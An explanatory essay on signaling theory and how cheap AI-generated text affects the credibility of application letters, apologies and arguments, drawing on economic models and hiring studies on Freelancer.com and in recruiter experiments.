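# What keeps communication credible once persuasive text costs almost nothing to produce

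## How a message can be believed when lying costs nothing

Signaling theory, a branch of economics, studies how someone who knows a fact can convey it to someone who cannot observe it. The sender knows the fact and sends a message, and the receiver reads the message and decides what to do. For example, a job applicant knows her own ability, and an employer has to choose whom to hire. Similarly, a supplier knows the defects of a product that a buyer is considering. In such cases the sender often gains if the receiver believes something false, and the receiver knows this. Economists worked out the main answers in the 1970s and early 1980s, and biologists developed a parallel theory for animal signals.

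Large language models have made the problem more pressing because anyone can now write a fluent letter tailored to its reader in seconds, when it once took a competent person hours. How much this matters for a channel depends on what gave readers reason to believe its messages before. A message is informative when it is more likely to be sent in one state of the world than in another, and the ratio of the two probabilities is its likelihood ratio. If nine in ten able applicants send a polished letter and only three in ten weak ones do, the ratio is three and the letter is some evidence of ability. If nine in ten of both groups send one, the ratio is one and the employer learns nothing from it.

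### Talk that costs nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, bind no one and cannot be checked by the receiver. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can inform a receiver even when the sender has a motive to mislead. If their interests differ only somewhat, the sender can still convey rough information, which becomes less precise as their interests diverge.

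To illustrate the simplest version of their model, suppose a department asks a finance office for money. The department's true need is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the department knows it. The office wants its grant to equal the need, and its loss is the square of any gap between the two. The department wants a grant that exceeds its need by a fixed amount b, its bias, and its loss is the square of the gap between the grant and that higher target.

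Exact reports cannot last here. Suppose b is 0.04 and the office takes every figure at face value. A department that needs 0.50 will then report 0.54. Once the office learns to subtract 0.04, the department will report 0.58, and the inflation has no natural stopping point. A vague report, such as "our need is moderate", can last because a department that exaggerates has to move up a whole category and may end up with more than it wants.

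Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the arithmetic. The department divides the line from 0 to 1 into intervals and names only the interval that contains its need, and the office grants the midpoint. Take a cut t between two neighbouring intervals, the lower of length l and the upper of length u. A department whose need is exactly t has to be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise departments near the cut would switch. Its target is t + b, so t + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints, t − l/2 and t + u/2. That halfway point is t + (u − l)/4, and so u − l = 4b. Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If there are N intervals and the first has length L, they fill the line when NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. L is positive, and the scheme possible, only if

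2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.04, four intervals meet the condition, with a value of 0.96, but five give 1.6 and fail. The four intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, with cuts at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the office responds to the four messages with grants of 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. A department that needs 0.15 would like 0.19. The honest message brings 0.095, which is 0.095 too little, while the next message up brings 0.345, which is 0.155 too much, so the department tells the truth. With b = 0.12, at most two intervals meet the condition. The cut is at 0.26, the grants are 0.13 and 0.63, and the department can say only whether its need is "small" or "not small". When b is 0.25 or more, even two intervals fail the condition, and the department's messages convey no information.

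The intervals widen in the direction of the bias. If a department that always wants more reports a small need, the office learns the need quite precisely, but if it reports a large need, the office learns only that the need lies somewhere in the upper half. Statements against the sender's known interest are more informative than statements in its favour, and a receiver can use this rule of thumb well outside the model.

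Distrust also hurts the sender. With b = 0.04, a department that could commit to exact honesty would have an expected loss of 0.0016, the square of its bias. Under the four-interval scheme its expected loss is 0.0148, about nine times as much. An honest sender therefore has good reason to look for a way to be believed, and most of the rest of the theory describes such ways.

The two sides can also end up communicating nothing, which is worse than communicating coarsely. An equilibrium is a pair of habits, one for each side, from which neither side gains by departing alone. If the office ignores every message, the department may as well send noise, and if the department sends noise, the office is right to ignore it. Economists call this the babbling equilibrium, and it exists at every level of bias, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Equilibria with any number of intervals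 up to the maximum also exist. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, the one with the most intervals is better for both sides than any other, judged before the sender learns the facts, but nothing in the incentives guarantees that the parties will find it. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands.) The two sides may therefore stop exchanging information even when an equilibrium with informative messages is available to them.

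In laboratory versions of the game, people often convey more than the best equilibrium permits, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues observed the same in language models. They gave eight models the true number, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. Unless the prompt hinted at intervals, the models typically announced the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows this habit can recover the true number by subtracting the bias. This doesn't establish that the models are honest, because the receiver in the experiment was a statistical procedure fitted to the messages themselves, and vagueness would only have raised the sender's loss. It is unknown how the same models behave when vagueness benefits the sender.

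### When the cost of a message sorts its senders

When the interests of sender and receiver differ too much for talk to be believed, the sender can use a costly signal, an action that is worth taking for one type of sender but not for those who would imitate it. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, gave the standard account. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Education of level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, and it does not make either type more productive. An employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y\* and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers stay away if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones enrol if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that the educated workers are the more productive ones, and has no reason to change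 the rule. This outcome is called separating because the two types behave differently, which lets the receiver tell them apart.

Spence called it a critical assumption that the signal costs capable people less. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it.

A job application letter shows how AI affects such a signal. Suppose that being believed capable by an employer is worth 100 to an applicant. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes a capable applicant time and effort worth 40. It takes an incapable applicant 140, because they have to find out what the job involves and work out something sensible to say about it. The capable applicant gains 60 by writing and the incapable one would lose 40, so only capable applicants write. The employer can therefore treat the letter as evidence of capability even if nothing in it is useful.

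| Cost to a capable writer | Cost to an incapable writer | Who writes for a prize of 100 | Prizes for which the letter separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 140 | Only the capable | Between 40 and 140 |
| 1 | 1 | Everyone | None |
| 20 | 70 | Everyone | Between 20 and 70 |

If AI brings both costs down to 1, everyone writes, and no prize, however large, will separate the two groups. In this outcome, called pooling, different types behave alike and the receiver learns nothing. Pooling can persist. Suppose half the applicants are capable, so a letter is worth 50 to its writer when everyone sends one, and employers treat anyone who sends none as incapable. Each applicant still prefers to pay 1 and get 50, so employers keep receiving letters that don't help them identify the capable applicants. Spence described the same problem in his own setting, where a job requirement can be stable even though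 it conveys no information, and any individual who skips it is worse off.

If AI merely halves the costs, to 20 and 70, a letter is still weak evidence of ability. Everyone writes while employers still treat a letter as proof worth 100, but employers will notice the change and the value of a letter will fall. If half the applicants are capable, it settles at 70, where an incapable applicant is indifferent about writing. Every capable applicant then writes, and so do three in seven of the others, so 70 percent of letters come from capable people and the likelihood ratio is seven to three. An employer could restore full separation by asking for twice as much writing or by offering a smaller prize, such as an interview instead of a job. Neither remedy works if the costs are equal, because fifty letters at a cost of 1 each are as easy for the incapable as for the capable.

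Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) make the same distinction in *Undermining Mental Proof*. They argue that a signal collapses if AI lets high-cost senders produce it as cheaply as low-cost senders. If AI instead halves both costs, the signal keeps some power but can no longer support such large benefits. A signal's credibility therefore depends on the gap between the two costs, and hiring data can show how much of that gap remains for real application letters.

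Wojtowicz and DeDeo add a case in which sincere and insincere messages take the same effort even without AI. A devoted friend and an indifferent one would each need about an evening to write a careful apology, but only the devoted friend expects enough from the friendship to think the evening well spent. This difference in expected benefit makes the apology a sign of devotion, but only while writing it takes enough effort to put the indifferent friend off. Having a machine write the apology removes that effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite experiments by Glikson and Asscher in which people rated apologies as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Help with spelling and grammar did not have these effects, as one would expect if readers care about the thought behind an apology rather than its polish.

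### Facts a sender can withhold but not falsify

Senders don't need costly gestures when they can prove what they say. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The salesman may conceal any of them or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom found that the buyer's best policy is what he called "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that anything withheld is bad. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. Milgrom credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of verifiable disclosure to both.

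Suppliers can have reason to publish their test scores even when nobody forces them to, because silence groups them with suppliers that scored lower. Suppose five suppliers have laboratory scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a buyer pays each supplier an amount equal to the score it expects that supplier to have. If all five keep silent, each receives the average, 60. The suppliers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The buyer then knows that a silent supplier has a score of 20, 40 or 60 and pays the average, 40, so the supplier with 60 publishes too. The average for the remaining two is 30, so the supplier with 40 publishes, and the buyer can infer that the last silent supplier scored 20.

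The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the supplier has something to withhold, an assumption Milgrom made explicit. If some suppliers never ran the test, a silent supplier may simply have no result to report, and the supplier with 20 can stay silent and pass for one of them. Whoever runs a channel can therefore make silence informative by asking every sender the same question and recording who declines to answer. Readers can't infer anything from silence after an open invitation to submit "any relevant information".

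Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable items up to that limit, and the buyer assumes that every omitted item is no better than the worst one reported. This fits a reader with limited time who faces a long AI-written case. Ten good points selected from a thousand are weaker evidence than ten selected from twelve, and the reader usually doesn't know how many there were to choose from.

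### The price of a false signal

For some time, many biologists believed that honesty in animals requires waste, as the letter example may suggest. In the 1970s, Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is an honest sign of quality because only a strong bird can bear the burden, an idea known as the handicap principle. The proposal was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and claimed that any honest signal of quality must be a handicap, according to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*.

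Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that signals can be honest without being costly to honest senders. Their simplest example is an animal that can advertise any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it advertises more. Every animal then advertises its true quality at no cost, and receivers can rely on the advertisement completely. They also showed that smooth, less drastic cost functions give nearly the same result, provided that the cost rises steeply just beyond the truth. The cost a sender would incur by lying keeps signals honest, even if honest senders incur almost none. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, have since restated the point in terms of trade-offs.

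In the letter example, the cost of 140 for a false letter deters less capable applicants from sending one, while the cost of 40 for an honest letter benefits no one. If honest letters cost nothing and false ones still cost 140, the letters would separate applicants just as well, and each capable applicant would save 40.

In some sparrow species, the size of a male's black throat patch indicates how well he fights. The patch takes almost no resources to grow, but other birds can test it by starting a fight, and they attack males whose patch exaggerates. Lachmann and colleagues admit that this example is somewhat contentious. A peahen can't test a mate this way, because his quality shows only later and by chance in the offspring, so she has to rely on a sign that takes a lot of resources to produce. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals to take few resources where the parties have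 the same interests or the receiver can verify the claim, and many resources elsewhere.

They also observed in 2001 that when a signal is costly to produce, senders are always under pressure to find cheaper ways to produce it, and a series of such innovations can make the signaling system collapse. Senders have no way to lower a cost that receivers impose. The effort of writing was a production cost, and the language model is an innovation that lowers it. A used-car dealer who claims 30 miles per gallon for a car that gets 20 risks a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, and the risk is the same whether he wrote the advertisement himself or had a machine do it.

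Receivers who punish dishonesty may also misjudge an honest signal and punish its sender. Lachmann and colleagues showed that such errors increase the burden on honest senders. A reader who penalises people on the mere suspicion that they used AI creates this problem.

### What cheaper text leaves standing

The condition for cheap talk, 2N(N − 1)b < 1, depends only on the bias b and the number of intervals N. It does not include the cost of producing a message, which Crawford and Sobel assumed to be zero. Cheaper text therefore does not make talk less credible between parties who want the same thing. A colleague's note that the meeting has moved to Tuesday is as credible after AI as before it, even if AI drafted the note. But the receiver has to know who sent the message. The bias of an unknown sender is also unknown, and a machine that can imitate the colleague's style can be believed as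 if it were the colleague.

Easily generated text threatens messages that were believed because they took effort to write, such as application letters, apologies and personal letters to officials. Effort was evidence because attention is scarce. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that each person has one brain, so hours spent on one reader can't be spent on anything else. They expect the damage to fall mostly on people outside trusted networks and formal institutions. An applicant without connections often had little to offer besides the letter, while one with a well-known referee can do without it.

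This theory identifies four supports for credibility, and receivers learn nothing from a channel that has none of them, however good its prose. The first to look for is shared interests, which require only that the receiver can tell who the sender is and what the sender wants. Signals that are harder for liars to send than for honest people can still work, but the difficulty that matters is the liar's, and it must now come from something AI does not make equally easy for everyone. Checkability depends on the claim rather than the writing, so a badly written message with a testable claim can deserve more belief than an eloquent one without. When a claim could be checked, a sender's silence about it is also evidence.

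The threat of punishment once a lie is discovered can deter people from lying. The punishment may be a forfeited deposit, a court penalty or, in repeated dealings, a damaged reputation. Honest people give up almost nothing under this system. According to Lachmann and colleagues, it predictably fails when people interact only once, when no one can ever verify the claim, or when the lie brings in more than the punishment takes away.

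## Finding out what the effort of writing used to tell the reader

Suppose a foundation notices that nearly every application it receives is now fluent, specific and well organised. Before it redesigns the form or bans AI, it needs to work out what its readers used to learn from a good application. They may have taken it as a sign that the applicant could do the work, or had studied the foundation's field and cared about it. A skills test would replace the lost evidence of competence, but not of commitment. Few organisations had to separate the two before, because a good application was evidence of both.

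### The hidden fact behind a text

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use the term mental proof for an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about the mind of the person who performs it. Some mental proofs are costly signals. Others work by what cryptographers call proof of knowledge, in which people show that they know something by doing what would be nearly impossible without knowing it. Such a test works only if people who have the knowledge can pass it and people who lack it almost always fail. A tax adviser can still write a sound memo on an obscure rule, but someone who knows nothing about tax can now get a similar memo from a chatbot, so the memo no longer shows that its sender knows tax.

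An apology works in both ways. The effort behind it shows devotion, and its content shows that the writer understands what happened, because a good apology has to describe the offence in detail, recognise the harm and accept that the behaviour broke a norm. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that a heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that seems offhand. If a machine may have written the apology, the recipient can no longer be sure that the sender understood the harm.

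Their other examples separate these facts further. A cold email to a company used to show that the writer knew something about the industry and was interested enough to spend time learning about the company. Obscure detail in a technical interview shows knowledge, whether or not the candidate cares about the job. A volunteer's reply on a crisis hotline matters to the caller mainly because someone chose to listen, which a machine's reply wouldn't offer even if it were wiser.

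Four kinds of hidden fact cover most of these cases, and each has its own later test.

| Hidden fact | Writing that used to show it | Later event that tests the reader's inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do a task | A proposal that works through a client's problem | The client rates the finished job highly |
| Knowledge of a subject | A correct answer with obscure detail | The writer solves a related problem unaided |
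| Interest in this reader | A cold email about the company's own work | The writer accepts an offer and stays |
| Sincerity | A detailed apology | The writer does not repeat the offence |

Employers could learn several of these facts from a job application letter. In Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, a labour economist treats the letter as a signal of both an applicant's quality and their interest in the job. If an employer loses the evidence of interest but still hires competent people, it may not notice the loss until they leave.

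Many individual proofs can also be evidence about a group. If a hundred people each make an effort to express the same view, an observer can infer that many others hold it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect machine-written messages to mislead readers who don't know how little effort they take. Once readers know, they will start to discount sincere messages too.

### What employers could no longer see

Hiring offers the best evidence so far, because employers' choices and workers' later performance are both recorded. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, a site where employers post short jobs and freelancers send a price and a brief written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade the proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly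 read the job post and understood the goal of the task. Questions about tailoring counted twice as much as those about skills, grammar and tone, and a proposal copied from an earlier one got no credit for tailoring. The site's click data also showed how long each worker took to apply after opening a post.

Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half on each proposal. Even that little effort helped employers choose among an average of 29 applications per job. On jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less.

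Employers valued tailoring but showed no detectable response to clean grammar, a professional tone or lists of skills. The same worker scored higher for tailoring on proposals that had taken longer, so the score reflected attention to a particular job as well as lasting differences between workers. Among the workers whom employers hired, those who had spent longer on the application were more likely to finish with a five-star rating. A tailored proposal was therefore evidence of effort, which in turn was evidence of good work. Galdin and Silbert call the underlying quality "ability", but in their model it can differ from job to job for the same worker, so it includes something close to interest in the job.

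By the spring of 2024, one standard deviation of tailoring was worth only $15. The fall in dollars understates the change, because scores had spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. The weight employers gave each point had fallen by almost two thirds. They were right to give it less, because a higher score no longer predicted better work. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the 18-point scale went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of a five-star job. Afterwards, the estimate was close to zero and precise enough to rule out the earlier figure. Among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, those that had taken more time scored lower on this scale.

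The time a worker spent still predicted good work about as well as before, but employers could no longer tell from the text how long that was. With other characteristics held equal, workers who spent twice as long were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to do a five-star job before ChatGPT and 3.2 points more likely after it.

All of these results are measurements, but comparing two periods can't show that AI caused every change. The number of applications per job, for instance, rose from 29 to 63. To estimate who would lose if written signals disappeared, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the market before ChatGPT, then simulated that market without proposals, leaving employers with prices, reputations and other visible characteristics. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.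 Without proposals, workers have to compete on price, and abler workers tend to have higher costs. Visible characteristics are a poor substitute for proposals because they explain only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

In the simulation, employers hire less able workers but pay about 5 percent less, and their overall gain from the market rises slightly. Workers' gain falls by about 4 percent. An employer who looked only at its own results might therefore see no problem. The simulation goes further than the real market had by 2024, when employers still gave tailoring some weight. It also leaves out any productivity gains workers might get from AI.

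### How a minority of users can devalue everyone's letters

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at Freelancer.com's introduction of its writing tool. The site launched the tool without notice in April 2023 and gave it only to members on certain paid plans, so Cui and colleagues could compare workers who gained access with those who didn't. They used about 5.5 million letters for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring more simply than Galdin and Silbert did, by comparing the keywords in the letter with those in the job post and giving more weight to rarer words.

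Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, by 0.43 percentage points. For workers who used the tool because they had access, the estimated gain was 3.56 points, about half the usual callback rate of 7 percent. Both estimates are uncertain, and Cui and colleagues report that they are significant at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level. The effect faded after two months, perhaps because employers learned to recognise the tool's letters. The estimated effect on job offers was too imprecise to interpret.

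The change in the letters' value is clearer. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 percent, and the link with offers fell by 79 percent. Only about 17 percent of letters came from the tool. Some workers may also have used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, but the falls were about as large when Cui and colleagues accounted for that release.

Their model explains how a minority of users can have such a large effect. Suppose that a letter's quality is the sum of the worker's productivity and luck, each with a variance of 1. An employer who sees a letter 2 points above the average will attribute half of that to luck and estimate that the worker is 1 point more productive than average. Now suppose that half the workers get a tool that adds 1 point to any letter. There is now a 68 percent chance that the writer of the same letter had the tool, and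 the employer's estimate falls to 0.66. The employer can't see who had the tool, so the estimate falls equally for a worker who wrote the letter unaided. In the model, workers without the tool are hurt both because employers trust their letters less and because their competitors' letters have improved.

The tool also helped weak writers more. Workers who had tailored their letters most before the launch gained 27 percent less in tailoring than those who had tailored them least. Letters from different workers therefore became more alike, which made it harder to tell who had written good letters without the tool.

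### The part of a letter that AI did not improve

Findings about short bids for freelance work may not apply to longer applications for permanent jobs. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues studied such applications in two experiments, reported in *Labor Market Signals* (accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026). In spring 2024 they gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. They let some students use ChatGPT and gave them a short prompting guide. Two recruiters from the relevant company then graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

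The students with ChatGPT wrote letters that were better by 0.22 standard deviations, though this estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. Weaker letters improved most. But the students were not significantly more likely to get an interview. The letters improved mainly in their opening and closing sections, while recruiters' interest in an interview depended most on the motivation section and on the letter's layout and clarity. Students often asked ChatGPT for help writing about their motivation, but it did not significantly improve that section. It cut language errors by more than a third, but its longer words made the letters harder to read.

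This suggests that the recruiters were looking for interest in the particular job, and that GPT-3.5, the model the students used, couldn't give convincing reasons for it. The evidence is limited, because an experiment with only 137 students could have missed a modest effect on interviews. GPT-3.5 was also already far from the best model at the time, and a current model given a student's CV and the company's recent reports might do much better.

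In the second experiment, 401 recruiters from an online panel each judged five of the letters. Those who knew only that some letters had involved ChatGPT identified them correctly 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Recruiters who were told which letters were which didn't mark down those written with ChatGPT, but they gave higher marks to the best unaided letters and were more willing to interview the students who wrote them. So the recruiters valued evidence of unaided work but couldn't find it on their own. Abbas Nejad and colleagues also estimate that AI-written letters could reduce the efficiency of matching workers to firms by up to 0.8 percent. They used a calibrated model for this estimate because neither experiment observed actual matches.

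### When AI makes the reader more accurate

It might seem to follow that AI always makes writing less informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that this depends on who gets the most help from it. In their model, the quality of a sender's pitch is

s = a + e + Gg + ε,

where a is the sender's effort, e is expertise, g is the boost the sender would get from AI, and ε is luck. G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if it isn't. The reader knows whether AI is available and sees the quality of the pitch, but doesn't know how much AI helped this sender.

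Effort turns out not to affect the reader's accuracy. An extra point of quality brings the same reward to every sender, and an extra unit of effort costs everyone the same, so all of them choose the same effort. The reader can work out what it is and subtract it. The remaining question is how closely the rest of the pitch follows expertise. If ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch, the reader's average squared error is

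(1 − ρ²) × the variance of expertise.

The error left after reading a pitch ranges from zero, if the pitch reveals expertise perfectly, to all of the reader's original uncertainty, if the pitch is unrelated to expertise.

To see what AI does, let expertise and luck each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the quality of a pitch has a variance of 2, half of which comes from expertise, so ρ² is 0.5 and the error is 0.50. Now let the AI boost have a variance of 2, and let c be its covariance with expertise. The covariance is positive if experts tend to get the larger boosts and negative if non-experts do. The covariance between expertise and quality becomes 1 + c, and the variance of quality becomes 4 + 2c. The error is then

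1 − (1 + c)² / (4 + 2c).

| Situation | Variance of pitch quality | Reader's remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance −0.5 | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| AI, covariance 0 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| AI, covariance 0.62 | 5.24 | 0.50 |
| AI, covariance 1 | 6.00 | 0.33 |

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, AI acts as another source of luck and the error rises to 0.75. If experts benefit much more than others, the gap between their pitches and everyone else's widens, and the reader does better than before. The break-even point is a covariance of about 0.62 between expertise and the boost, or a correlation of about 0.44. In theory, AI could also help if it improved non-experts' pitches so much more than experts' that a poor pitch became a sign of expertise. Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely, and it can't happen with the variances used here.

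Proposals on Freelancer.com were most informative before ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert estimated that the correlation between a proposal's score and the worker's ability was 0.55 in that period. By the same formula, an employer who relied on the score alone would still have faced about 70 percent of the original uncertainty.

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports experiments run in 2023 with 343 senders and 801 receivers. Some senders wrote job applications for data science and management consulting, and others wrote business pitches for retail and education. Each sender had experience in one of the two fields but wrote for both, first unaided and then with the option of having ChatGPT rewrite the text. Receivers with experience in the relevant field estimated the chance that the writer was an expert. They knew whether ChatGPT had been involved, so the experiments don't capture the confusion that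 hidden use adds in ordinary hiring.

On average, ChatGPT reduced the receivers' accuracy by 4 to 9 percent. They became less able to tell which writers were experts, though their average estimate of the share of experts was 45 percent with and without ChatGPT, close to the true share of one half. The size of the loss depends on the measure. The receivers' uncertainty rose by about 4 percent, and their squared error rose by 8 to 9 percent on a logarithmic scale. But the ordinary average of the squared error only rose from 0.30 to 0.31, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

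The receivers were also not very accurate to begin with. Always answering "50 percent" would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the receivers managed under either condition. Across the whole experiment, the receivers gave an estimate above 60 percent to 36 percent of the experts' pitches and 32 percent of the others. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, so even a favourable judgement was very weak evidence of expertise, and there was little information for AI to destroy.

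The result was the opposite for senders from countries where English is not a main language, such as France, Mexico and South Korea. Among them, experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts did, and the receivers' squared error fell by roughly a sixth. For senders from English-speaking countries, the error rose by slightly more than a sixth. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone who has worked in education in Mexico knows the field's English terms and can steer ChatGPT towards a good pitch, while a non-expert with the same command of English can't. They suggest that a native speaker without expertise can keep asking questions until the pitch sounds right.

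This reversal is plausible, but it needs more evidence. It was statistically clear for squared error but not for the receivers' uncertainty, which the model predicts should move in the same direction. ChatGPT also improved these senders' pitches less than others', whereas the model predicts a larger improvement where experts gain most. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of a general ban on AI. If a foundation receives applications from many countries, a ban could hide the expertise of people whose only weakness is their English.

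Galdin and Silbert expect another exception when senders want to inform rather than persuade. In a less crowded market, freelancers could use AI to explain which kinds of work they prefer, and employers would have little reason to distrust them. Here the two sides share interests, so cheap talk was already credible and AI only makes it clearer.

### Testing a channel

These studies used AI models from 2023 and 2024, and their results differ between groups of senders. Anyone who runs a channel should therefore measure how it has changed rather than rely on a figure from hiring. The foundation described at the start of this section can do this with its own records.

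The foundation should first write down the hidden fact it wants to learn and a later event that would confirm it. It can check whether an applicant finishes the project within a year, for example, but "quality" is too vague. It should also ask whether the fact still matters. If grantees will use AI for their reports anyway, their ability to write without it may no longer be worth testing. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, workers' effort still predicted good work after their text had stopped revealing that effort, so employers had reason to look for another way to observe it.

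The most important test is to compare what happened to accepted applicants before and after AI came into use. Suppose that before AI, 70 percent of successful projects had a top-rated application, compared with 35 percent of failures, a likelihood ratio of two. If the figures are now 75 and 70 percent, the ratio is 1.07 and the ratings have become almost useless, even though readers are giving more top marks than before. The overall success rate may not change when this happens. On Freelancer.com, the share of jobs that workers completed barely changed after AI came into use, but the link between their proposals and their performance disappeared.

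The foundation sees outcomes only for the applicants it chose, and it has to allow for that. Someone who won a grant with a weak application probably had another strength, such as an impressive earlier project, so applications look less informative than they were. The change between the two periods is more reliable than the figure for either one, provided the foundation hasn't changed how it selects. It could avoid the problem by awarding a few grants by lottery among all eligible applicants.

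Outcomes can take years to appear, so the foundation should also check whether applications have become more alike. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT reduced the variance of receivers' quality ratings by about 9 percent and the variance of a standard readability score by more than half. But a wide spread doesn't guarantee that the text is still informative. On Freelancer.com, the standard deviation of the tailoring score rose from 3.0 to 4.6 while the score stopped being a useful predictor. The table above shows how this can happen. When the AI boost is unrelated to expertise, the variance of quality doubles, but the reader's error still rises by half because the new differences reflect who got more help from AI.

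A better check is whether applications still distinguish between people the foundation already knows to differ. It could ask experienced grantees and newcomers to write sample applications with their usual tools, then have its readers rate the applications without seeing names. In the experiments, experts' pitches outscored non-experts' by 0.18 points on a five-point scale when written without ChatGPT and by 0.13 points when written with it. The difference between those two gaps is well within the margin of error, so a small test of this kind will detect only a large narrowing of the gap.

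The quickest sign may be that readers start to rely more on other evidence. When senders could use ChatGPT, receivers in the experiments were willing to pay 6 to 9 percent more for other evidence, such as a background check or market research. On Freelancer.com, workers' review scores became about 5 percent more predictive of callbacks after the AI tool arrived. The foundation can look for similar changes in its own process, such as more requests for interviews or longer discussions of applicants' past work.

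Such changes show that readers trust the text less, but their distrust may be mistaken. The recruiters in the Dutch study couldn't tell which letters involved ChatGPT, so a reader who rejects an application because it "sounds like AI" is probably guessing. The foundation should compare its readers' behaviour with the projects' outcomes. If readers have stopped relying on applications that still predict which projects succeed, the foundation can show them the figures before it spends money on a new way of selecting projects.

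## How far a well-made argument should move the reader

Employers read an application letter to judge the person who wrote it, but people usually read an argument to judge whether its reasons support its conclusion. On that view, it shouldn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the argument. But most readers can't check every reason in an argument about a new drug or a trade deal, so they also rely, often without noticing, on the fact that someone managed to make a good case at all. If good cases are harder to make for false claims than for true ones, that fact is evidence that the claim is true.

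How far a strong case should move a reader depends on how often true and false claims get one. Nobody has measured the real figures, so these are only illustrative. Suppose a reader hears 100 surprising claims, of which 20 are true, so she gives each a 20 percent chance at first. Suppose also that a capable advocate can find a strong case for 80 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of four. Strong cases then accompany 16 true claims and 16 false ones, so hearing one should raise her belief in the claim from 20 to 50 percent.

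Now suppose that AI can produce a strong case for 98 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones. On average, strong cases accompany 19.6 true claims and 72 false ones. A true claim is only about 1.09 times as likely as a false one to have a strong case, so a strong case should raise the reader's belief only to about 21 percent, even if an identical case would once have justified 50 percent.

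| | Strong case exists for true claims | Strong case exists for false claims | Belief after meeting one | Belief after searching in vain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| With AI | 98% | 90% | 21% | 5% |

The last column shows that the lack of a strong case is still good evidence against a claim, but the reader will seldom have that evidence. In this example, 68 of the 100 claims lacked a strong case before AI, and only about 8 lack one afterwards.

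These percentages depend on the reader as well as the writer, because a strong case here means one in which the reader finds no flaw. A tax lawyer can spot the flaws in most bad arguments about tax, so AI may hardly change how far a convincing argument about tax should move her. When she reads about vaccines, her percentages may be much closer to those in the second row.

### Arguments written backwards from a conclusion

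Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, illustrated the problem in *The Bottom Line* (2007) with an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills in the reasons above. Box B has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, and box A is suspiciously shiny. The arguer leaves out every sign that favours box A. Yudkowsky points out that nothing the arguer adds above the bottom line can make it more likely to be true, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

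He contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who lists all the signs on both boxes and only then writes down an 85 percent chance that the diamond is in box B. If the signs had been different, the inquirer would have written a different number. Asking a language model for the strongest case for box B produces the arguer's page, while asking which box is more likely to hold the diamond produces something closer to the inquirer's. A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell which request produced it.

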